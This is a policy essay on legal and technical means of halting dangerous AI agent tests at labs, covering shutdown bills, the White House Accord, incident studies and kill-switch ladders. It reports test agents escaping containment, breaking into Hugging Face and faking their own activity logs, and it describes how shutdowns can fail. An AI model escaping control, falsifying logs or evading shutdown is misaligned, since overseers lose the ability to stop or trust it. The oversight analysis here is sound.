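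Ball was about to join OpenAI, but he stressed that the views were his own. Sacks, on the other side, makes a claim that supports Ball's first premise. He says Anthropic had refused a request before the export directive came. If he is right, the next lab to receive a request had good reason to think an order might follow.

The third premise is the weakest. OpenAI complied under protest, but Anthropic had refused the Pentagon a few months earlier despite serious threats, so labs evidently can refuse when they care enough. Ball also predicted that the approach would break the AI industry within three to six months, but the government lifted its restrictions within weeks, so his prediction went untested. His stronger complaint is that no one knew what a lab had to do to get a model approved. Londoño made the same complaint about the export directive.

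Even if Ball is right about releases, the argument does not easily apply to tests. The government had leverage over GPT-5.6 because OpenAI wanted to sell it, but OpenAI could keep running the model internally while the public waited. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the test that reached Hugging Face. The government delayed the model's release but had no effect on that test, and agents were on the public internet by July 8, about a day before the general release.

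Kratsios argued in a television interview on September 20 that a company can stop on its own if it believes its technology is unsafe. (凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes Business Insider's account of the interview.) He added that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. He was responding to executives like Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had written that the break-in at Hugging Face convinced him the industry needed to slow down.

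Kratsios is right that no law requires a lab to run a dangerous test. His reply is fair to executives who ask the government to restrain them while carrying on as before. But a lab that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors, which is a reason to want a rule that applies to every lab. His reply also assumes that the lab is worried. OpenAI's responders did not think the run had to stop on June 27, and in the escape case the lab has already refused.

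### The White House Accord

Nine days after that interview, Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business includes Elon Musk's xAI. The two-page document describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

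1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

Unlike the executive order's review, the Accord covers training, and it was plainly written with the summer's incidents in mind. Under the Accord, companies should make sure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But a duty to fix problems does not oblige a company to stop, and the Accord gives no official the power to order either. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. He also said he was considering a ten-person board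 to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the Accord as a path toward self-regulation, though he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection matters more for dangerous tests, because a company that decides which controls count and hires the auditor who checks them can satisfy the Accord while running a test that an outsider would stop.

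The Accord had no deadlines at first. A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed on some deadlines with the companies on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* has a weaker commitment on the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" convene by the January date. The pledges are still voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

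The task force may be the most useful part of the arrangement in an emergency, because a call from its members would get a chief executive's attention. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it, and one of the vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating two of the signatories.

### What a government customer can stop

The government is also a large customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Agreements like these can give officials the power to halt work, but only work the government pays for.

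The standard stop-work clause in federal contracts lets the contracting officer order a company in writing to stop all or part of the contracted work. The officer does not need evidence of danger or a judge's approval, and the company must comply immediately. The order lasts up to 90 days, or longer if both sides agree, after which the government must cancel the order or end the part of the contract it covers. If the government cancels the order, the company can claim the extra costs the delay caused.

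If the Pentagon had hired a lab to test how well its agents could attack a military network, the officer could therefore stop the test. The lab could still run the same exercise at its own expense, because the clause covers only work under the contract. The clause would not have covered ExploitGym, which was OpenAI's own test. Some agreements may not include the clause, since the Pentagon has bought some AI work through "other transactions", flexible deals outside the usual contracting rules. Officials would have to negotiate a stop-work term into those deals.

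Federal agencies can also suspend a company from new contracts if they have adequate evidence of serious misconduct and need to act at once. The suspension takes effect before the company has answered the charges. It does not require the company to change anything, though most companies that do a lot of business with the government would want it lifted.

The supply-chain label that the Pentagon put on Anthropic in early 2026 was a harsher version of the same pressure. The law behind it addresses the danger that an adversary could sabotage a military system through a supplier. It lets the Pentagon keep a company out of certain contracts and keep its products out of other contractors' military work. Defense Secretary Hegseth at first claimed a broader power, announcing that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This threatened much of Anthropic's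 revenue, because the firm sells to large corporations, many of which have defense contracts.

Anthropic refused to give way and won in court in August, so officials who try to use contracts to stop a test may also fail. An official who threatened a lab because its agents were inside someone's servers would have a far better reason than Hegseth had. The label would still fit awkwardly, because a lab that has lost control of its agents is not an adversary attempting sabotage.

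Companies with little government business have less to lose. The Pentagon also wants the most capable models for itself, so a lab may doubt that the Pentagon would carry out a threat to stop buying them.

### Who can halt a test inside a lab

The three best-known labs have each published a framework for handling dangerous models, and each assigns the decision to its own people.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets up a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, who review the evidence and make recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides what to do. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse leadership's decision. If a model reaches the highest risk level, Critical, OpenAI is supposed to stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

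Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves decisions about training and release to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Earlier versions committed the company to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, arguing in part that a lab that paused alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Kratsios does not address this problem. The change shows that a company may abandon a promise to stop when its competitors have made no such promise.

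Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company writes a response plan when a model comes close to a dangerous level of ability, and one or more internal councils review the plan.

All three frameworks are mainly about what a model can do. The immediate failure in July was in containment, which can fail even when a model has not crossed any new threshold. When that happens, the person best placed to act is an on-call engineer working under operating rules such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit on unresolved alerts. A framework that assigns slow decisions to a committee may leave it unclear whether that engineer can end an expensive run over her manager's objection.

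A company also chooses what its pause covers. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work over a model called Astra but continued other work. A partial pause can be sensible, but officials can learn little from the word "pause" in an announcement about which agents are still running.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's safety committee has a firmer basis than the others because two states insisted on it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is still controlled by its nonprofit parent. The attorneys general of California and of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to object when it restructured in October 2025. In return for not objecting, they obtained commitments that OpenAI set out in memoranda with them.

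The OpenAI nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can oversee safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can also require measures to reduce risks, including halting a release even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the business but may attend its board meetings. Other members may sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the business. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

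Whether the committee can halt an internal test is less certain. The strongest measure the agreements mention is halting a release, and the prototype in July had no release to halt. But the committee's oversight extends to development, and ending a test is an obvious way to reduce its risk. It would be odd if the committee could block a finished product used by millions of people but could not stop an escaped prototype. OpenAI's management could argue that the committee's power covers only releases, though that would be embarrassing to argue while agents were attacking another company.

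The states' own position is weaker, because neither attorney general can tell the committee to halt a test. If OpenAI abolished the committee, hid information from it or ignored its decision, an attorney general could probably ask a court to make the company keep its commitments, relying on the memorandum and on the state's power over charities. If the committee looked at the evidence and let the test go on, there would be no broken commitment to enforce. Bonta's November lawsuit seems to reflect this limit. It includes complaints about OpenAI's testing but is based on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on the memorandum he had signed a year earlier.

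### The two cases without a binding order

In the escape case, the company that finds the agents calls the White House task force on Friday evening. Trump announced in September that the task force would coordinate the response to AI systems that get out of control. Clayton can call the lab's chief executive within the hour. He can't order the lab to stop, so he would have to mention possible consequences of refusing, such as an export letter covering the lab's commercial models or a suspension from new contracts. Most labs would stop before midnight. This is probably the quickest way to end the test, and it requires less proof than a judge would want.

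It fails if the lab thinks the threats are empty or unlawful. A lab that has already turned away a victim who had logs may think so, and Anthropic's victory in August would encourage it. Clayton, who is not obliged to call, would also have to be persuaded that a theft of code from a private company was worth the trouble.

If the lab is OpenAI, the victim should also try to reach the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which could meet by telephone over the weekend and require the run to end. At Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the people named in the frameworks are mostly the executives who have just refused, or their subordinates, so the victim would have to appeal to the directors.

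In the warning case, officials have much less leverage. The White House is unlikely to threaten a lab over one employee's account of agents that have not escaped the lab's systems. The testing center could ask to see the logs, but the lab could decline without breaking any law. From next year, the employee could take her concerns to the lab's external auditor, who would at least know how the controls are supposed to work. The auditor could report to the board committee but could not stop the run.

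Her best chance is therefore inside the company. A board committee can open the logs on the day she complains, without having to find that anyone has been hurt or that a law has been broken. At OpenAI, it could overrule the superiors who allowed the run to continue. But it would have to trust her judgment over theirs while relying on them to explain the logs.

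## Whether an order to stop could be carried out

A judge, agency or board committee that decides to stop a test still depends on other people to notice the problem in time and end the run. Perez provides most of the evidence on how often they succeed, from a study of recorded AI harms and a survey of the rules on stopping AI systems. Colgan and colleagues examine cutting off the electricity as a last resort.

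### What stopped AI systems in recorded incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near harms. His copy, from May 2026, contained 1,480 incidents. He set aside 80 to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model read a summary and up to eight reports per incident without seeing the other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

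In 972 of them, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The 241 stops came from five sources:

- a company's decision about its own system (76)
- an order from an agency or other executive body (58)
- a court order (41)
- a cutoff by a platform or cloud provider (34)
- an automatic technical cutoff (32)

A kill switch in the strict sense was the least common way to stop a system. Companies, including platforms and cloud providers, stopped 110 systems, and governments stopped 99. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, and a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

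The 80 percent figure depends on what counts as a stop. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count. He therefore lists no stop for a shopping mall that put its security robots away within days of one hitting a child. But he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and it is hard to see how the two cases differ.

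### Missing law and missing technology

Perez also asked whether anybody could have stopped the 972 systems that kept going. In 340 cases, somebody had a switch or legal power to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, either the technology to stop the system or the authority to use it was missing. He found no case in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

Of those 632 cases, 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked technology. One example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and challenged it in court, but no institution took responsibility for suspending it.

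The result reverses for agentic systems, where 30 of the 35 gaps were technical and only 5 were legal. If the same were true of AI labs, a new legal power to halt tests would achieve little until somebody built the technical means to stop them.

But the 30 technical gaps are weak evidence about whether an AI lab could carry out an order to stop. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots, which may lack the technology to detect a hazard in time. Only six involved software agents. A lab running agents on its own computers normally has some way to end the run, as OpenAI did in July.

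The coding is also uncertain. In 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what stopped the system. They agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. Corrected for chance, their agreement on feasibility was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Perez notes that this measure can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. He has no agreement figure for the choice between legal and technical gaps. He also checked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five.

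Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, which made the legal share larger. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. The rule has little to do with agents, but the models were least reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. Perez decided the disputed agentic cases himself, and he describes the breakdown by autonomy as exploratory.

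This is limited evidence about internal tests, and the 80 percent figure cannot be used to estimate how often labs fail to stop them. The database covers deployed systems and depends on public reports, and Perez's copy predates the summer's disclosures. A dangerous run that a lab quietly ended within ten minutes would probably never reach the database, nor would an escape that nobody noticed.

### Forty sets of rules, seven with a binding stop

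Perez's survey covers forty laws, treaties, technical standards and company frameworks on AI. He looked for a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a requirement to build in the ability to stop. Seven instruments contain at least one of these in binding form:

- the EU AI Act
- Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and its newer AI Basic Act
- Vietnam's AI law
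- China's 2023 measures on generative AI and its 2026 measures on humanlike chatbots
- California's AI Transparency Act

Only the EU Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law target a system in operation. The others mostly stop a company from providing or using a service. California's Transparency Act, which concerns labels on AI-generated content, requires a provider to revoke a license within 96 hours if the licensee alters the system so that it can no longer include the required label. No American AI law sets a deadline for stopping an agent inside another company's servers.

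The count of seven out of forty makes the law look somewhat weaker than it is. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, and nine are technical standards or company frameworks, most of them voluntary. Perez also omits articles 57 and 76 of the EU Act, which let national officials suspend certain supervised or real-world tests. But these two articles would not help much with an internal test at an American lab.

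His more useful finding is that none of the seven sets out the order in which several companies should act to stop a system, or requires anyone to confirm that it has stopped running.

### Six places to interrupt an agent

Companies may have to act in a particular sequence to stop an agent, because an agent combines a model with other software. When an agent sends an email, for example, the model only produces a request, and a separate program with the password to the email account carries it out. The model and the program often run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where somebody could interrupt this process.

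| Place | Who usually controls it | What remains after a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's output** | The model's developer | Instructions the model has already given |
| **The agent's access to tools and accounts** | The company using the agent | Any other tools the agent can use |
| **The server running the agent's program** | That company or its cloud provider | The model, and the possibility of restarting the program elsewhere |
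| **The servers running the model** | The model's developer | The program, with requests it has already sent |
| **The processors** | The chip maker or a regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls govern who can acquire them |
| **The power supply** | The utility or data center | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere |

The July incident added another place, the channel that the agents used to exchange messages.

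Perez found no law in force that provides for a halt at several of these places at once. A halt also does not undo what an agent has already done. Ending OpenAI's run would not have removed code from Hugging Face's servers or recovered the repositories the agents had downloaded. Hugging Face had to clean its own systems, and other victims might have had to do the same.

### A test on the lab's own servers

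An internal test is easier to stop because the lab both develops the model and uses the agent. The lab normally controls at least the first four places in the table, so one order to it can cover them all.

Ending the run may still take some work. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that powerful systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. OpenAI took until July 29 to find and shut down the last version of its prototype. After the incident, it changed its response system and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Such procedures could also help officials, because a lab that can stop a run automatically can obey an order within minutes.

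If a judge orders the lab in the escape case to end its run, the order should name the run and the model versions it covers, and require a responsible engineer to confirm under oath that all of them have stopped. Unlike an inspector who can see whether miners have left a tunnel, a judge cannot see whether a process is still running in a data center, so someone independent should check the engineer's confirmation soon afterwards.

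If the lab disobeys an order to stop, the judge can punish it for contempt, but the agents will keep running until someone shuts them down. A lab that rents its computers is easier to stop because the cloud company can turn them off. Under federal rules, an injunction also binds anyone who knows about it and actively helps the lab to disobey. It might therefore bind a cloud company that received a copy of the order and kept the test running. Judges can also sometimes require an uninvolved company to help carry out an order, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1977 in a case about a telephone company.

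If the lab owns the data center, officials may need its staff to identify the machines running the test. Shutting down the whole building would be simpler, but it could interrupt unrelated services for millions of customers. A judge would probably put pressure on the executives first.

### Agents running elsewhere

An order to the lab may still be enough even if its agents' programs are running on other companies' servers. As long as those programs depend on a model at the lab, the lab can stop the model from answering them. But if a copy of the model itself is running elsewhere, the lab may have no control over it, and officials would need to reach whoever runs those computers.

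Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on this harder situation. In their example of a commercial hacking agent, a developer has licensed its model to another firm, which modified it and runs it on rented machines. The developer cannot shut it down. Running a model also takes much less computing power than training one, so more places could host it, and they are smaller and harder to find.

The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive:

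1. The developer or the company using the agent detects the problem.
2. The developer or a cloud provider disconnects the agent from the network or revokes its passwords.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Officials compel network companies to disconnect the facility.
6. A utility, grid operator or government agency cuts the power.

Each step depends on somebody who may be unable or unwilling to act. If an operator refuses at the fourth step, a court order could overcome the refusal, but getting one would take time. The fifth step requires many private companies to cooperate, and it could fail if even one connection is missed. According to the paper, the legal powers available for that step are unsuitable, untested or both.

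Cooperation among companies can work without legal powers, but it is fragile. Perez describes how security firms, internet service providers and the organizations that manage domain names formed a voluntary group to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. One participant recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. Those members at least wanted to stop the worm, whereas a company hosting an agent might worry about losing a paying customer.

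### Cutting off the electricity

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States had to cut the power to an AI system tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial facility. Officials might eventually get a court order, but it could come too late.

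Even a lawful order to cut a data center's grid power might not turn off its computers. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes the loss of more than 3 gigawatts of data center demand in Virginia. To stop an agent by cutting power, officials would also have to order the operator to turn off the backup supply, and an operator willing to do that could shut down the servers instead.

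The paper's conclusion seems right, since the federal electricity powers that come closest are meant to keep power flowing or protect the grid. But it should not discourage anyone from trying to stop an internal test. Cutting the power matters only after the earlier steps have failed. In the escape case, they have failed because the lab is unwilling to act, and a judge has ways to pressure it to act. Officials also know which company to contact and can probably find out where its computers are.

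The paper criticizes current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That criticism is fair for agents running on unknown or foreign computers, but who decides is still the larger problem for a test on a lab's own servers.

### How officials would find out

Officials can order a halt only after they learn that a test has gone wrong. Regulators do not appear to have been first to notice any of the escapes that labs disclosed this year. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, outside researchers found the agents on the German wiki, and Anthropic discovered its incidents by searching old records.

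Victims do not reliably give warnings, as Anthropic's incidents showed. Business customers often find faults in a released model before its developer does, but an internal prototype has no customers to find them.

From January, New York and Illinois will require labs to report some incidents within 72 hours. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a proposed federal duty to report incidents to a government department within seven days. The department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. A week is too long if the purpose is to stop a test, since the break-in at Hugging Face lasted three days.

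A shorter deadline would help only if the lab recognized the incident. Perez points out that many rules on stopping AI let the regulated company judge whether a problem is serious enough to require action. A company that mistakenly decides a run can continue, as OpenAI did on June 27, will not report anything.

Employees who disagree with such a decision are therefore important. In October, Connecticut joined California in protecting safety staff at frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee in the warning case could call the state attorney general that evening, but neither state's law guarantees that an official with the expertise to understand her report will be available.

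Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside labs, with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea. An evaluator with that access could check the logs on the day of an alert and give officials a second opinion. But the arrangement depends on contracts with the labs, and the right to publish would not oblige evaluators to alert a regulator immediately.

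From 2027 to 2030, Connecticut will also test a system in which independent organizations check whether AI models meet safety standards. Taking part is voluntary, and the state may not use the resulting evidence in its own enforcement cases. This limit may encourage labs to take part, but it would be a serious drawback in an emergency, because the people who know most about a lab's controls could not help the state prove its case against the lab.

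### Preserving the evidence

A hurried halt can destroy the information officials need to justify it. Perez warns that cutting the power may corrupt the logs. Of the binding rules he surveyed, only China's 2026 measures on humanlike chatbots require a company to preserve records when it stops a service. This requirement applies when the company discovers a major security threat.

An order to stop a test should usually require the lab to disconnect the agents from the network first. This protects other companies, and the machines can stay on while staff copy the transcripts, the network logs and the state of the software. The lab can then end the run. Similarly, under American workplace law, a judge who closes a dangerous workplace must let in the people needed to shut it down safely. If the agents are also damaging the lab's own systems, there may not be time to copy everything before ending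 the run.

Some records should come from outside the test environment. In July the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so investigators needed copies that the agents could not alter. A victim's logs are useful for the same reason, and also because the lab cannot delete them.

Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. But prosecutors have to prove intent, and many companies routinely delete old logs to save space. The first official to contact a lab should therefore tell it to stop deleting them, even before deciding whether to seek a halt. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records, but their letter came three weeks after the break-in ended. In the warning case, a prompt request would put little burden on the lab and would protect the evidence needed to decide whether the employee was right.

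Investigators also need the model that escaped. It would be better to seal it and limit who can use it until they have finished than to destroy it as a precaution, although the FTC has made companies delete models. OpenAI could run its follow-up experiments on the July incident only because it still had the models.

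## Proposed powers to order a shutdown

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, members of the House introduced two bipartisan bills that would let a cabinet secretary shut down an AI system without going to court first. The AI Kill Switch Act would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security but would not cover testing. The FRONTIER Act would give it to the Secretary of Commerce and would cover testing, but only when the danger is catastrophic.

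### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsor the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. It applies to companies that operate an AI system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Developing the system must have taken computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.

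The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. If the Secretary determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the company would have to take whatever proportionate action the Secretary ordered. The bill lists four measures, which companies must always be technically able to carry out:

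1. stop the model from producing output
2. cut off its users
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
4. shut the system down

Only the first and last would do much to an internal test.

An incident qualifies if a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. It also qualifies if unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The first three conditions do not require injury, so they seem to describe the July agents well.

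However, the incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside a test. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", which the agents had left by the time they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that ExploitGym was still "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. A court could reasonably accept either argument, and an official in the escape case would have to guess which one it would accept.

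The sponsor's copy of the bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the exclusion for tests fits the incident so poorly. Lieu nevertheless presented the bill as a response to a model that has "gone rogue and escaped its guardrails" (quoted in Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Some exclusion for tests is sensible, as in the state reporting laws, but Congress could write it to stop applying once a system leaves the test environment. Homeland Security could not make this change itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and technology but not of incidents.

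It is also unclear whether the bill covers a lab's unreleased prototypes. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others. On a broader reading, a lab with one big commercial model would be responsible for every system it runs at that scale. The broader reading makes more sense, because the narrow one would exempt even a best-selling new model for the rest of its release year. Under either reading, a lab that sells nothing is exempt.

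In the warning case, the department could subpoena the logs, but the testing exclusion would probably prevent it from ordering a halt. The employee would have a better chance of getting one if the agents had hidden their actions from a monitor while doing ordinary work, such as writing the lab's code.

After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and records and confirm that it has complied. The department must then check that it has, for example by inspecting the site. The order has no expiry date, and the bill sets no conditions for lifting it.

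A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and its request would be denied automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. It could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The penalty for disobeying would be up to $20 million a day, but only after a hearing, so the Attorney General would have to sue to stop a defiant lab over a weekend. The bill also forgives violations caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it, so a lab whose off-switch failed in an emergency might pay no penalty.

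### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This wording clearly covers internal tests. The power would apply to any developer above the computing threshold used in the state laws, whether or not it sells anything.

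The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The order would take effect on delivery and last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making new findings.

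Every order must state the criteria for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. The Secretary must answer a developer's request within 14 days. These rules would have addressed most of the complaints about the June export directive.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model, such as the one OpenAI missed in July. It would bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue, which could include a cloud company. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring ten years in prison.

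The main difficulty is meeting the bill's trigger, an imminent catastrophic risk. As in the state laws, a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and stealing a software company's code falls far short of that. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so the disaster itself doesn't have to be close. In the escape case, Commerce could argue that agents breaking into companies at will already present such a risk, because their next target could be a hospital.

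The lab would object, with good reason, that this reading makes any model with strong hacking abilities an imminent risk all the time. But it could not take that objection to a judge by Monday. Under the bill, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, unless the developer claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it.

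The bill has some protections against abuse. The Secretary may not issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The developer can also demand a hearing within the department, which must show adequate evidence and decide within 30 days. But the Secretary may choose the hearing officer, and most agent tests would be over before the decision.

### Certified auditors and the president's other powers

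The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire an auditor licensed by Commerce, called an "independent verification organization," and give it access to unredacted records, including those on internal use. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

In the warning case, the employee could therefore take her report to the auditor, who would have a right to see the logs. The auditor could not stop the test, and agents probing a sealed environment might not meet the catastrophic standard, but Commerce would get an informed opinion from outside the lab.

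Commerce would also learn of more incidents than state officials do. The bill would require developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours even if nobody is hurt, while the state laws require a report only if someone is killed or injured. The July break-in would almost certainly have been reportable under the bill.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but identifies two weaknesses. First, a developer needs an auditor only if it has both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a lab with no revenue could spend far more than that without needing one. Second, Commerce could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. The second weakness is worse for emergencies, because the Secretary could still halt a test at a lab without revenue but would have no power over a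 dangerous model that stayed below the threshold because of better algorithms.

A further clause makes section 8 the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The clause would discourage officials from stretching export controls or the Defense Production Act for this purpose. But it could lead to disputes about motive, since an official could claim to be acting against foreign espionage or ordinary harm to consumers. And if the Commerce Secretary hesitated during a real catastrophe, no other department could step in on that ground.

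### Other proposals, and where they stand

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a very large model. A full shutdown included stopping training, which makes this duty broader than the one in the Kill Switch Act. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, but the attorney general could have sued over violations and asked a judge for an injunction. The bill also banned uses that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm but exempted training and reasonable evaluation, so a lab could have argued that the ban did not cover a test like ExploitGym.

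Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. This objection is weak for internal tests, because a large model can be dangerous before anyone outside the lab uses it.

According to Perez, after the export directive of June 2026, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A power limited to deployments would not have stopped the July test or Anthropic's own cyber tests.

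Perez proposes emergency orders to infrastructure companies. These orders could stop a test on rented computers even if the lab refused to cooperate. He also proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every point where someone could interrupt it, and a right for officials and independent evaluators to see the evidence. That access would help most in the warning case. This is an academic proposal, and neither House bill adopts all of it.

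| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may use it?** | Homeland Security Secretary | Commerce Secretary | A judge, if the attorney general sues |
| **On what evidence?** | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk, then written findings | A violation of the act |
| **Does it reach internal testing?** | Doubtful, because of the testing exclusion | Yes | The shutdown duty covers training; the ban on unsafe use exempts evaluation |
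| **How fast?** | Immediately, after consultation | On delivery of the order | When the judge rules |
| **Who reviews it?** | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | A hearing in the department; a court only after a final order | The judge, before the order issues |
| **What must happen before restart?** | No set test | The developer meets criteria stated in the order | What the judge requires |
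| **Status in early December 2026** | In committee | In committee | Vetoed in 2024 |

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends on January 3. After that, the sponsors of both bills would have to reintroduce them. Lieu may then have more influence, because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will hold the majority.

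OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). But Lieu would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones, and the FRONTIER Act's original text does this for audits and incident reports. Trahan's November plan to preserve stronger state laws would remove much of that disagreement, but no new bill text had appeared by the end of the month.

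### Which body should hold the power

Lieu argues in *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* that the federal government needs "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models. That supports giving the power to some federal body, but not necessarily to Homeland Security. The best argument for that department is that its agency CISA already helps companies respond to break-ins, and an escape like July's looks like a break-in to its victims. CISA has less experience judging whether a lab's explanation of its model's behavior is credible.

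King prefers Commerce because the FRONTIER Act would leave most technical judgments to private auditors, who could recruit former lab engineers and compete on quality. Commerce would license the auditors and intervene only in emergencies. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in the department's testing center, which would need the money because it has recently lacked a permanent leader. Developers would choose and pay their own auditors and may prefer lenient ones, so competition could also reward leniency. The threat of losing a license is supposed to prevent this.

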